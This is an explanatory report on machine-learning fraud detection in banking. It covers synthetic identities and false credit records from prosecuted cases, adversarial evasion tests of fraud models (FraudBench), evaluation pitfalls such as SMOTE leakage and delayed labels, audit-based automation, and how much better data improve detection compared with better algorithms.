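A new applicant has no payment history with the bank, so the bank has less information to check a false identity against. A *synthetic identity* combines real details with invented ones. Corey Cato of Atlanta and his co-conspirators took real people's Social Security numbers, some of them children's, and attached false names and dates of birth. According to the US Department of Justice, they used these identities to open lines of credit and stole nearly $2 million from financial institutions. A judge sent Cato to prison and ordered him to pay $1.9 million in restitution.

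The number in such an application is genuine, so it passes a check that it exists. The name, the date of birth and every feature that depends on them, such as the applicant's age, are false. Children's numbers probably appeal to fraudsters because a child has no borrowing record that could conflict with the invented one. The lender's best independent check is to ask the authority that issued the number whether it belongs with that name and date of birth. Since the borrower doesn't exist, no cardholder complains when the money disappears. If the lender then books the loss as an ordinary bad debt, the false application enters the training data with the wrong label.

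A forged identity document usually affects the fraud model through a single field, the result of an earlier identity check. In its catalogue of attacks on financial AI, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes the use of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or sound) against banks' identity checks as a threat to the procedures around a model rather than to the model itself. If a fake face or passport passes the check, the fraud model receives "identity verified: yes". Honest applicants nearly always have that value, so it lowers the fraud score. A forged payslip affects the model through another field, the stated income.

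A bank can guard against falsified documents by checking them with the issuer. A forger can copy the look of a passport but can't produce the issuing state's digital signature, which the bank can read from the passport's chip. The tax authority or the employer can confirm the figure on a payslip, provided the bank finds the employer's phone number itself instead of taking it from the application.

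A cloned voice can produce a false match at a bank that recognises callers by voice. It can also deceive an investigator who phones about an alert, so that the bank releases the payment and records the fraud as legitimate. Calling a number the bank held long before the alert, or asking the customer to confirm in the banking app, gives some protection because neither check depends on how the voice sounds.

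### False records in a shared source

Lenders use credit bureaus as an outside check on what applicants tell them. But the bureaus rely on *furnishers*, companies that report how their customers have paid, so a dishonest furnisher can create a good history for someone who doesn't exist.

In February 2013 US prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a large-scale scheme to feed false data to credit bureaus. The conspirators invented more than 7,000 people and set up dozens of sham companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*. Some of these companies acted as furnishers and sent the bureaus false credit histories for the invented people, who supposedly owned the companies or worked for them. The bureaus accepted the histories as genuine and added them to their files, which made the invented people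 appear to have excellent credit. The conspirators then borrowed as much as they could in these people's names and never repaid it.

The scheme required more than 1,800 postal addresses and millions of dollars to run. It obtained more than 25,000 cards and caused over $200 million in confirmed losses. These were allegations in 2013. The Department's *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Conspiracy* reported that courts had convicted and sentenced 22 defendants by January 2018.

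The 25,000 cards come to about three and a half per invented person, which illustrates the danger of a shared source. Suppose three lenders each approve one synthetic applicant in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would approve only one such applicant in a thousand. But if their models rely mainly on the same false file, an applicant who gets past one will probably get past the others. For the same reason, a lender gains little by adding a second model that uses the same bureau record as the first.

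The scheme also weakens an assumption behind *FraudBench*, in which Zeng and colleagues treat credit-bureau records as safe from attackers. The New Jersey conspirators didn't need to edit existing records because they added new ones, and the models that used them had no basis for treating those fields as doubtful. In the paper's attacks on a neural network that screened online payments, the average number of altered records that changed the model's decision while keeping every category valid was 94. That number fell to about four when the researchers froze the fields that a fraudster couldn't control. On loan applications, though, freezing such fields gave no protection, because changing what borrowers report about themselves was enough for the attack to work.

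Checking a second database does not necessarily help either. In Suffolk County, New York, prosecutors described a ring whose shell companies reported invented people to credit agencies as customers and backdated the records to make the histories look years old. According to Newsday, law enforcement officials said one member also inserted the identities into public databases that financial institutions use to verify information. A bank that compared the two sources would have found that they agreed. Adam Arena, whom officials called the mastermind, was later sentenced to 4 to 12 years, according to the Suffolk County District Attorney's Office.

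An accurate payment history can still be misleading. In one case, the US Department of Justice alleged that defendants opened card accounts under stolen and synthetic identities, kept them in good standing until the borrowers looked creditworthy, then made large purchases and never repaid them. The early payments were real, but they gave no useful indication of what the people behind the cards intended to do next.

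### Input checks and their limits

The simplest defence is a *schema test*, which checks that each field is present, has the right type and falls within a permitted range. It would catch a transfer dated 31 February or a negative amount, but not an incorrect amount of €2.40, because that is a valid amount for a transfer.

A schema test can also do harm if nobody plans for the records that fail it. Metro's system rejected customer records when the address, postcode or country was blank or in the wrong form. Without a customer record, it also rejected the account and every transaction on it. The test worked as written, but it left those customers unmonitored. The FCA found that Metro did not regularly review the rejected accounts and transactions. Junior staff tried to raise the problem in 2017 and 2018. A steering group agreed to a review in January 2018, but the decision disappeared from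 the final minutes.

Counting records takes little effort and would have exposed Metro's main fault early. From December 2020 the bank compared the number of records it sent each day with the number that the monitoring system had received or rejected, and sent an email if the totals differed. Such a count detects missing records but not wrong values. At Equifax, the scores would have been wrong even if every record had arrived with every date in a valid format. To find that kind of error, a firm can score the same people with the old and new code before release and look for a shift. Equifax compared scores afterwards to measure the damage. Such comparisons work only for faults that affect many people at once, because a single synthetic applicant among a million real ones won't noticeably change the average.

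Some systems pull extreme values back into a normal range. Zeng and colleagues tried this on their neural network by clipping every number more than three standard deviations from the training average. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve during attacks that could alter only the fields a fraudster could change.

| Data | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.367 |
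| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.326 |
| Loan applications | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Clipping did not help on any of them. The attack moved each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so a value that started in the normal range was still there after the attack changed it. Clipping probably also did some harm, because an extreme amount is often a real sign of fraud.

When a field is missing, the system needs a fallback that doesn't treat the gap as a sign that the payment is legitimate. A bank can keep a second model trained without the field, apply fixed rules, or hold the payment until someone has checked it. Holding payments is the safest option but quickly becomes expensive. If 1% of a million payments have a missing field, investigators get 10,000 extra cases, about as many as all the false alarms in the first worked example. If the fallback is lenient, a fraudster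 who discovers that payments without device data face weaker checks can block the device data.

Cross-checking sources can catch false data that passes format tests, but only if the sources are independent. Asking a furnisher to confirm its own report is not an independent check. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB found that in the vast majority of them Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without any review. False records could also return after being deleted, because Equifax's matching rules could let the same information back in when a different company submitted it.

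The CFPB's order required Equifax to monitor the furnishers themselves. Equifax had to track how often each one gave illogical answers, confirmed disputed information as accurate or drew repeated disputes, and identify those whose data it should remove. These measures suit careless lenders with real customers, but they would not detect a sham company whose customers are all invented, because nobody would file a dispute.

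## Measuring a model when its test data are incomplete or unrealistic

If the labelled payments that a bank holds back for testing are easier to classify than real traffic, or contain a much larger share of frauds, a poor model can get an excellent score. Published research is especially prone to this because most researchers can't get bank records and have to use whatever data are public.

### Public and simulated data

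The best-known public dataset comes from the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB). It holds 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, and 492 of them (0.17%) are frauds. For privacy, the publishers replaced most of the original fields with 28 unnamed numbers, each a weighted mixture of those fields. Only the time and amount are still readable.

Without card numbers, researchers can't look up a customer's history or add aggregated features. Two days of data are also too few to study concept drift or labels that take weeks to arrive. With only 492 frauds in the data, a test set made from a fifth of it has about 98, and each one moves recall by about a percentage point. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, so their test set had about ten frauds. Over three runs with different random splits, their neural network's area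 under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.683 with a standard deviation of 0.189. With that much variation, a difference between two models' scores may well be due to chance.

Simulated data solve the shortage of frauds, but the simulated frauds follow rules that the simulator's designers wrote. If the simulated thieves always spend large sums at night, a model can score well by learning that rule. The score then measures how well the model finds the kinds of fraud the designers thought of.

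### Random splits

Researchers often split their data at random, so the model trains on payments made after some of the test payments, which a bank can never do with live payments. A random split also divides runs of related frauds between the training and test sets. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, report that 37.5% of consecutive frauds in the ULB data are less than about a minute apart. If a random 80% of the payments go into the training set, the fraud closest in time to a given test fraud has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Some of these neighbouring frauds probably involve the same stolen card, although nobody can check that without card numbers.

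The fraud share also changes over time, and a random split hides this. Deng divided several datasets by time. By his counts, the fraud share in IEEE-CIS, a set of online payments released for a competition, was 2.8% in the first six weeks, 4.3% in the next four and 3.7% after that. In the ULB data, it fell from 0.31% in the first twelve hours to 0.14% in the next twelve. A threshold that suits one period can therefore produce too many or too few alerts in the next.

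Even splitting the data by date can overstate a model's performance. If training ends on 31 March and testing starts on 1 April, the model may learn from March frauds that customers didn't report until May. A fair test trains the model only on labels that the bank had by 31 March.

### Synthetic frauds that leak into the test set

Because frauds are rare, many researchers create extra ones with a method called SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). It takes a real fraud, x, picks another fraud that resembles it, x′, and places a new one at a random point between them:

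new fraud = x + δ(x′ − x), with δ between 0 and 1.

If the real frauds are for €100 and €140 and δ is 0.25, the new fraud is for €110. The method fills in the other fields the same way.

This is legitimate as long as the researcher splits the data first and adds synthetic frauds only to the training set. Adding them before the split causes *leakage*, meaning that information from the test set reaches the model during training. Balancing the whole ULB dataset takes 283,823 synthetic frauds, about 577 for each real one. If the researcher then holds back a quarter of the balanced data, the test set contains about 71,000 frauds, of which only about 120 are real. Nearly all the others lie between frauds that the model has already seen, or close to other synthetic frauds generated from them.

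Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed 20 studies of card-fraud detection and found or suspected this mistake in about half of them. One of these reported a recall of 100%. Many of the papers describe their method so loosely that the order of steps is a guess, so the true number could be higher or lower. (Hayat and Magnier call the vagueness intentional, which their evidence doesn't establish.)

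They deliberately made the mistake with very simple neural networks to show how much a flawed test can inflate a model's scores. A network with no hidden layer, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, reached a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 97.6%. With a hidden layer of 16 neurons, recall rose to 99.9% and precision to 99.2%.

Hayat and Magnier attribute these scores to the leak, but they didn't run the same networks on correctly split data, so the experiment can't separate the leak from other causes. One of those causes is the balance of their test set, in which half of the payments were frauds. At that mix, a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 99.2% imply a false positive rate of about 0.8%. With the same recall and false positive rate on the original data, where 0.17% of payments are frauds, precision would be about 18%. For the simplest network it would be under 7%.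 Even without leakage, the balanced test set could therefore make a model look almost perfect when most of its alerts on the original data would be false.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) describes the correct order of steps on the same data and includes a test on the original mix of payments. In that test, all its models had high recall and an accuracy above 97%. The test set had about 71,200 payments, including 123 frauds, so a model with 97% accuracy could still raise more than 2,000 false alarms.

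### FraudBench and the impossible loan

Researchers who test how well a model resists fraudsters need realistic attacks as well as realistic payments. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much the rules of such a test affect its result. Three of its four public datasets contain payments: the ULB card payments, 590,540 online payments from IEEE-CIS, and about 1.3 million simulated card payments. The fourth contains about 1.3 million loans from the US lender Lending Club, for which the models predict default rather than fraud. FraudBench tests a neural network, boosted trees, and a combination of both with a simpler statistical model.

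The main attack uses full knowledge of the neural network to adjust a record's fields in ten small steps, each in the direction most likely to change the model's decision. On its own, this produces records whose fields contradict each other. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% interest a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attack changes the instalment to $325 but nothing else, a lender's software could reject the application before the model scores it.

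An evaluator can discard impossible records after the attack finishes, or build the constraint into the attack so that it recomputes the instalment after every step. Zeng and colleagues tried both, and also a version in which borrowers could change only the fields they control. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three runs on the Lending Club data. Without an attack, it was 0.308.

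| Rules of the attack | Changed decisions with a valid record | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any record allowed | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| Invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Instalment recomputed at every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Instalment recomputed, only borrower's own fields changed | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

The attack failed because it often produced invalid loan applications, which a dishonest borrower could avoid by keeping the figures consistent. An evaluator who only discarded the invalid records would miss this and conclude that the model was almost unharmed. The 2,832 changed decisions are about a tenth of the test set, but they include changes in both directions, so not all of them would help a dishonest borrower.

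The attack had a higher success rate when it could change fewer fields, although it changed about 2,830 decisions in both of the last two versions. When it could alter every field, about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

The choice of rules can also change which model looks best. On IEEE-CIS, Zeng and colleagues used a second attack that needs no knowledge of a model's internals. The neural network did best when any record was allowed (0.109, against 0.037 for the boosted trees), but the boosted trees did best after filtering (0.548 against 0.432). Under attacks with built-in constraints, the combined model scored far lower than the neural network (0.030 against 0.412). Zeng and colleagues don't report how the boosted trees alone did under those attacks, so FraudBench doesn't show which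 model a bank should prefer against a realistic attacker.

FraudBench's attacks all target models that have already been trained, so they test evasion and provide no evidence about poisoning. FraudBench also splits its data at random, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on past fraud detects later fraud.

### Releasing some blocked payments at random

Banks can test on real traffic, but they lack labels for many of the payments they block. One remedy is to let a small random share of these payments through and wait to see which turn out to be fraudulent.

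If a bank is due to block 1,000 payments and releases 50 of them at random, each released payment stands for 20. If 20 of the 50 prove legitimate, the bank estimates that 20 × 20 = 400 of the 1,000 were legitimate. The sample is small, so the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the legitimate share is

0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50),

which gives roughly 260 to 540 payments. Halving the width of that interval would take about 200 releases.

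The calculation is an example of *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each observed case is weighted by one divided by its chance of being observed. The chances can differ between cases. A bank might release 10% of the payments just above its blocking threshold and 1% of those with the highest scores, and give them weights of 10 and 100 respectively. However, a single unusual payment with a weight of 100 can shift the estimate substantially.

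Weighting also corrects recall. Suppose there are 100 frauds, of which the model blocks 80 and misses 20. The bank releases a tenth of the blocked payments and so confirms 8 of the 80. If it counts only the frauds it knows about, recall appears to be 8 out of 28, or 29%. Weighting each of the 8 by 10 gives the correct recall of 80 out of 100. Unreported scams make recall look too high, but here it looks too low without weighting because the hidden frauds are ones the model caught.

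The drawback is that the bank knowingly lets fraud through. In the first example, 30 of the 50 released payments were fraudulent. If each was worth €2,400, the estimate cost €72,000. Releasing 200 payments would give a more precise estimate but cost four times as much. The bank could release only payments under €100, which would limit the loss to €3,000, but the result would apply only to small payments. It could also hold the chosen payments and phone the customers. That puts less money at risk, but phone calls tend to miss authorised push payment scams.

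### Delay, blocking and audits in one framework

Prati and de Faria combine these gaps in a single formula. For payment number k, the bank can see the label at time t only if

(k + Δ ≤ t) × A = 1,

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Δ is the delay before the label arrives, and A is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label and 0 if nobody does. The bank can wait out the delay, but no amount of waiting will produce a label when A is 0.

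For A, the important factor is how the bank or its investigators choose the cases to label. Simple counts are accurate on average if they choose at random from all payments, but biased if the choice depends on the model's decision, as with blocked payments. For this second situation, Prati and de Faria set the chance of a label at 1 for every approved payment and at b for every blocked one.

They tested the approach on the ULB data with simulated blocking, b set to 10%, and a decision tree that learned continuously. With no delay, simple counting underestimated recall by 0.43 on average over 15 runs. Inverse-probability weighting reduced the average error to 0.005. Simple counting also underestimated the false positive rate by about 22 percentage points, because most of the false alarms were among the blocked payments with no label.

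The test was unusual because the model was poor and the weights were exactly right. The model had a precision of about 0.7%, and in one run it blocked about a quarter of all payments, which no bank would tolerate. The weights were exact because the researchers had set the release probabilities themselves. In a separate simulation, auditors checked 30% of the flagged frauds but only 5% of the flagged legitimate cases, while the weights were calculated as if they checked both equally often. This made the weighted recall 0.23 too high. A bank could make the same mistake if its investigators swapped some randomly chosen cases for more suspicious ones without reporting it.

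A cheaper option is to fill in each missing label with the model's own estimate of the probability of fraud. On the ULB data with no label delay, this estimated recall almost as accurately as weighting did, provided that Prati and de Faria first adjusted the probabilities to match the labels that had arrived. With delays, it underestimated recall by about 0.14. Without the adjustment, the results were badly wrong. In one run, the F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best) appeared to be 0.947 when the true value was 0.012. Every payment without a label was one that the model had flagged, so filling in the labels with the model's own scores made those flags look correct.

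By definition, weighting can only correct for cases that had some chance of getting a correct label. The framework assumes that every approved payment eventually gets one, but a scam that the victim never reports has no such chance, so weighting cannot correct for it.

Recall also can't be calculated for a test window that contains no frauds. If frauds arrive independently and make up a share p of payments, the chance that a window of W payments contains none is (1 − p)^W. At the ULB fraud share, about 18% of windows of 1,000 payments would contain no frauds. If frauds come in clusters, more windows will have none than this formula gives. Some software records recall as zero for these windows, which looks like a sudden failure of the model. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting it as undefined.

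### Audits as a condition for automation

Random checks can also help a bank decide which payments to leave to the model. In Deng's framework, the bank sets a limit on the model's mistakes, such as 2% fraud among the payments it approves. Analysts handle the payments with middling scores and also check a random sample of the automated decisions.

Since old labels alone can't establish today's risk, as Deng's proof showed, his test includes an explicit allowance for drift. The model may approve a group of payments automatically if

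upper bound on past fraud rate + daily drift allowance × average age of the audits ≤ limit.

The upper bound is the highest fraud rate that is still plausible given the audits. On the first test day in IEEE-CIS, Deng had audits of 6,643 low-scoring payments, 85 of which (1.28%) were frauds. With no drift allowance, the upper bound was 1.906%, just below the 2% limit, so the model could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts handled the other 490 and checked 308 of the approved ones. According to the full labels, 1.48% of the approved payments were frauds. The audits were 15 days old on average, so a drift allowance of 0.007 percentage points a day would have raised the bound above 2% and stopped the model from approving payments in this group.

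With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the model never gets permission for a group whose true risk exceeds the limit. For this guarantee to hold, the bank must fix the model and the candidate thresholds beforehand. It must choose audits at random, with the same probability throughout a group, and decide which period's audits to use before seeing their results. Its drift allowance must be at least as large as the real drift. It must also spread its 5% chance of error over every threshold and every day that it tests, which makes each test stricter.

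Testing a strict limit takes many audits. Even if the auditors find no fraud and risk never changes, a single test at 95% confidence takes 149 audits for a limit of 2%, about 3,000 for 0.1%, and about 20,000 for 0.015%, which is the average share of fraud in European card payments.

Deng tried the framework on IEEE-CIS, the ULB data and Elliptic++, a set of bitcoin transactions labelled as lawful or illicit. He simulated the audits and a delay of three periods before each result arrived. A period was a day in IEEE-CIS, an hour in the ULB data and one of the dataset's own time steps in Elliptic++. The results below assume zero drift. Human review includes the audits, so the two percentages in each row add up to more than 100%.

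| Data | Limit on approved fraud | Audit rate | Automated | Human review | Fraud among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| ULB | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Elliptic++ | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The average fraud rates stayed below the limits, but a limit of 2% is more than a hundred times the fraud share in European card payments. When Deng applied the 0.1% limit everywhere, automation fell to zero in IEEE-CIS and to 3.4% in Elliptic++. More auditing did not always reduce the analysts' total workload. In IEEE-CIS, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut it from 27.0% to 23.2% of payments, because the extra evidence let the model approve more. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves raised it to 37.6%.

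The drift allowance matters even more. If the bank allows for risk rising by 2.5% of the limit in each period, automation drops to 5.4% in both IEEE-CIS and the ULB data, and to 59.5% in Elliptic++. At 10%, automation stops in all three. A bank will therefore be tempted to assume little drift. In a separate simulation by Deng, the framework's worst-case rate of approving an unsafe group was 4% when the allowance was correct, 61% when it was half the real drift, and almost 100% when it was zero. Setting the allowance 50% too high was safe but nearly useless, because the framework then approved only 1.2% of the groups that really were safe.

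The audit histories were too sparse to give a usable figure for the allowance, and no standard value forces a return to human review. Deng predicted that an allowance of 10% per period would also end automation on a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, but the model still handled 99.2% of them.

A simpler policy, which based its thresholds only on earlier audits, sometimes did better. On the ULB data, it automated 88.6% of payments with 29.1% human review, and the fraud rate never exceeded the limit. The policy has no protection if fraud changes, but the data cover only two days, so a test on them is unlikely to show the benefit of such protection.

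Deng's simulated auditors also never made mistakes, because they took each answer from the dataset's labels. Real analysts would sometimes record a scam as a legitimate payment, which would make the upper bound too low, and more audits would not reveal by how much.

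## How much better data improve detection, compared with better algorithms

The faults described so far suggest that data limit fraud detection more than algorithms do. Researchers can test this by improving the data and changing the algorithm one at a time. "Better data" can mean more informative inputs, more records or more accurate labels. Most of the experiments below change the inputs or the number of records, and none directly tests the effect of more accurate labels.

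### Card histories and later payments

The card payments that Nguyen and colleagues studied allow both comparisons. Aggregated features raised their random forest's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.163 to 0.219. The researchers then added the card's four previous payments and its next two. They gave the same information to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes payments in order and keeps a running summary. For the tests with later payments, they used a version that processes the sequence in both directions.

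| Data given to the model | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fields of the current payment | 0.163 | not tested |
| The same, with aggregated features | 0.219 | not tested |
| The same, with the four previous payments | 0.230 | 0.344 |
| The same, with the next two payments as well | 0.258 | 0.403 |

All the extra data raised the forest's score by 0.095, while replacing the forest with an LSTM (last row) raised it by 0.145. Even without aggregated features, the LSTM scored 0.313 from the current payment and the four before it, higher than the forest scored with all the data. So in this study the algorithm mattered at least as much as the data.

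A likely reason is that the forest received the sequence as one long row of columns. To recognise a pattern such as rising amounts, its trees need separate splits for every position. The LSTM applies the same calculation to each payment in turn, so it can learn the pattern once.

The gap might be smaller at a bank with better features. The 13 aggregated features cover only the past 24 hours, and Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which a random forest with hand-made features did about as well as an LSTM. They also prepared the data differently for the neural networks. They converted fields such as the merchant's category into numbers with a method that learns from all cardholders' payment sequences, so some of the apparent gain from the algorithm may come from that preparation. But deriving more features from the same history may not help much. In a thesis on card fraud, Jurgovsky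 found several very different sets of features that performed as well as the hand-made ones.

Which payments the model receives matters more than how many. Adding two more earlier payments raised the LSTM's score from 0.344 to 0.356, while adding the two later payments raised it to 0.403. Thieves often use a stolen card several times in quick succession, so later payments can confirm a suspicion. They can also clear a payment of suspicion, such as a surprising purchase abroad that is followed by more purchases in the same area. But a bank can use later payments only after the first has gone through, so they help it block the card sooner but cannot prevent the first fraud.

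All these models learned from the same labels, so the study doesn't show what better labels would achieve. There is some evidence that more labels help, since Amekoe and colleagues' boosted trees scored 22% higher with three complete months than with one.

### Pooling data between banks

A bank sees only its own part of a chain of transfers. If stolen money passes through accounts at four banks, each may see one ordinary payment in and one out. The operator of the payment system can see the whole chain but knows much less about the customers.

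Project Hertha tested what this wider view adds. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, ran the project with the Bank of England and published the results in *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* (2025). The project looked for accounts involved in money laundering, not for individual fraudulent payments. In the experiment, banks had full data on their own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, with coded identifiers for the sender and receiver.

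Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. With boosted trees, banks on their own found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk score as an input to their models, they found 49%. For types of scheme missing from the training data, the share they found rose from 33% to 41%.

Taking the higher of the two scores worked less well. The banks' models had to use labelled past cases to learn when the payment system's score was reliable, so even the benefit of pooling depended on labels.

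Hertha also compared boosted trees with a deep-learning model on the same data. The table gives their average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve as the area under it does.

| Data | All schemes, boosted trees | All schemes, deep learning | New schemes, boosted trees | New schemes, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alone | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Payment system alone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
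| Bank with the payment system's score | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

For all schemes together, pooling and deep learning each brought only small gains. (Elsewhere in the report, the figure for banks with boosted trees is 0.44, which would make the gain from pooling 0.06 instead of 0.02.) For new schemes, deep learning helped far more than pooling.

By far the largest difference in Hertha was between models with and without labels. On the payment system's data, a model that learned from past cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while one that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. Labels helped even with new schemes, where the figures were 31% and 5%. The two models used different algorithms, so labels may not account for the whole gap.

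All of these results come from synthetic data covering 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. The project trained a generator on anonymised bank data to produce realistic everyday payments, then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types based on published reports and expert advice. Most of those types spread money across several accounts, which favours a model with data from the whole network. The project also knew exactly which accounts were illicit, whereas real banks would pool labels with many gaps. Hertha is therefore good evidence that analysing the whole network could help against launderers who behave as the experts expect, but its figures are a poor guide to how much a real system would gain.

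Project Aurora, an earlier BIS project on pooled monitoring that finished its first phase in 2023, has the same limitation. It also used synthetic data, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*. In its report on Aurora, BIS calls real-world data crucial for understanding whether the approach is feasible and what effect it would have.

### Models pretrained on payment histories

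Payment companies have billions of payment records but few confirmed frauds. *Pretraining* lets a model learn from the unlabelled records. The model is first trained to predict information already in the data, such as a merchant that the researchers have hidden. The company then trains it further on labelled frauds. If this works well, a bank may need fewer labels than the earlier sections suggest. The results below on real payments are the companies' own figures.

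Revolut, a British financial technology company, pretrained its model on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The events include payments, app use and messages from the company. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports only relative changes, but its experiments help to separate the sources of the gain in fraud detection.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model against Revolut's fraud-specific baseline | +16.7% | +64.7% |
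| Medium model, with pretraining against without | +8.0% | +17.0% |
| Largest model against smallest (calculated from their figures) | +16% | +23% |
| Smallest model, with customer profiles against without | +46.8% | +85.6% |

The profile contains facts such as the customer's plan, region and approximate balance, and the date of the first top-up. Adding the profile improved the smallest model far more than making the model a hundred times larger did. This is the clearest support for the claim about data in any of the company papers, although removing the profile also removed the part of the network that processes it.

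Some gaps in the data barely affect detection, though. Revolut's live system sometimes scores a payment before the customer's latest events have arrived. When Ostroukhov and colleagues removed the events that such delays could affect, neither precision nor recall fell by more than 0.2%. The rest of each customer's history presumably contained enough information to make up for the missing events.

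Visa's results give more support to better algorithms. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. Its training tasks included predicting the next payment and recognising transactions already labelled abnormal. The model scored 2.12 times as high as Visa's existing system on an undisclosed in-house measure of abnormal behaviour detection.

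That comparison changes many things at once, but Yeh and colleagues also ran tests that kept the data the same. When they replaced the model's transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with an LSTM, the score fell to 1.44. When they kept the transformer but gave every training exercise equal weight, the score fell to 0.18. Even with six billion transactions, a poor training method produced a model much worse than the old system.

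Performance also kept improving as Yeh and colleagues added cardholders, while the benefit of a larger model levelled off. A larger network probably needs more data before its extra capacity is useful, so the gain came from increasing both data and model size.

The strongest evidence that such models work outside the laboratory comes from the payment company Ant International. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), Han, Jiang and colleagues randomly divided live payments between a new pretrained model and two existing systems, one of which used boosted trees. For the first eight weeks, the models scored card payments without affecting them. The 0.5% of payments that the new model rated riskiest included 29.8% of the frauds, compared with 7.4% for the boosted trees. Each model then made real decisions for about ten weeks, and the new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the boosted trees'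 rate.

Random assignment makes this a much fairer test than a comparison on old records, but Han and colleagues counted only outcomes recorded by 25 October 2026, 11 days after the trial ended. Cardholders may dispute a payment weeks later, so the final difference could be larger or smaller.

The trial also can't show whether the data or the algorithm caused the gain, because the new model combines ordinary transaction features with the payment histories of users, cards and devices and with links between users. On a sample of past payments, the model's average precision was 0.81% with the ordinary features alone, 1.06% with the links added, and 3.89% with the histories added as well. Each type of data has its own part of the network, so adding data also changed the algorithm slightly, but most of the gain required the histories.

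Han and colleagues also tested four pretraining methods with the same main network, unlabelled histories and training budget. The table shows average precision (%) when all the fraud labels were available for the final training.

| Pretraining method | Online marketplace | Group of other merchants | AlipayHK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.637 | 0.115 |
| CoLES | 0.492 | 0.387 | 0.115 |
| BYB | 0.509 | 0.768 | 0.053 |
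| CPC | 0.506 | 0.768 | 0.313 |
| Ant's own method | 0.568 | 0.869 | 0.836 |

In one of the businesses, two pretraining methods gave worse results than no pretraining, so a large stock of unlabelled payments does not guarantee better detection. The differences are less certain than they appear in the table because each figure averages only three runs. For Ant's own method on AlipayHK, the standard deviation was 0.414, about half the average.

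The same team, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains in *TRIDENT-Seq* why pretraining can fail. In one type of exercise, the model receives the start of a customer's history and has to pick its continuation from several candidates. This can be too easy. If one customer makes many small payments and the others make a few large ones, the model can find the right continuation without learning how people use their cards and devices. Ant's method offers candidates with similar overall activity, so the model has to rely on finer differences.

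Good pretraining can compensate for a shortage of labels. With a quarter of the labels, Ant's pretrained model did better on both merchant datasets than the same network trained from scratch with all the labels. AlipayHK's training data contained only 732 frauds. With a tenth of its labels, or roughly 73 frauds, the pretrained model reached an average precision of 0.821%, against 0.115% for the network trained from scratch on the full set. The standard deviation was again large, at 0.334.

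Pooling histories from different businesses had mixed results. For the group of merchants, Han and colleagues compared pretraining on the group's own histories, on the marketplace's, and on an equal mixture. The mixture gave the best result of the three when they used 25% of the labels and the worst when they used 10%. All three were still better than no pretraining.

Visa has published another model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), which it says detects anomalous transactions significantly better than a production system. Han and colleagues compared versions of it and of Revolut's model with Ant's on 24 million synthetic card payments from IBM. Average precision was 0.216 for *TransactionGPT*, 0.341 for Revolut's model and 0.383 for Ant's. Ant had an interest in the outcome, and the payments were simulated, but the scores show how much results can differ on the same data. Ant's lead also depended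 on the number of alerts, as Revolut's model caught slightly more of the frauds among the riskiest 0.1% of payments.

### When more data repeat the same bias

These experiments don't support a general rule that data matter more than algorithms. A better algorithm can help more than extra data when the records already contain a useful pattern that the old model can't exploit, as with the card sequences in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The rule holds better when the records lack necessary information, because no algorithm can use a customer profile it never receives, and extra records don't help if they have the same gap.

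Suppose that 1% of a certain type of online purchase is fraudulent but victims never report 40% of these frauds. The bank's records then show a fraud rate of 0.6%. If p is the true rate, η the unreported share, q = (1 − η)p the recorded rate and n the number of purchases, then the typical error of the bank's estimate is

√((ηp)² + q(1 − q)/n).

The first term under the root comes from the bias, which doesn't depend on n. The second is due to chance and shrinks as the bank collects more records. The typical error is 0.41 percentage points with 10,000 purchases and 0.40 with a million, and it stays there however many more the bank adds. A random sample of 2,000 purchases with correct labels would have a typical error of only 0.22 points.

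If victims report stolen cards but not scams, the scams are recorded as legitimate payments. Training a model on more of these records only strengthens its tendency to classify scams as legitimate.

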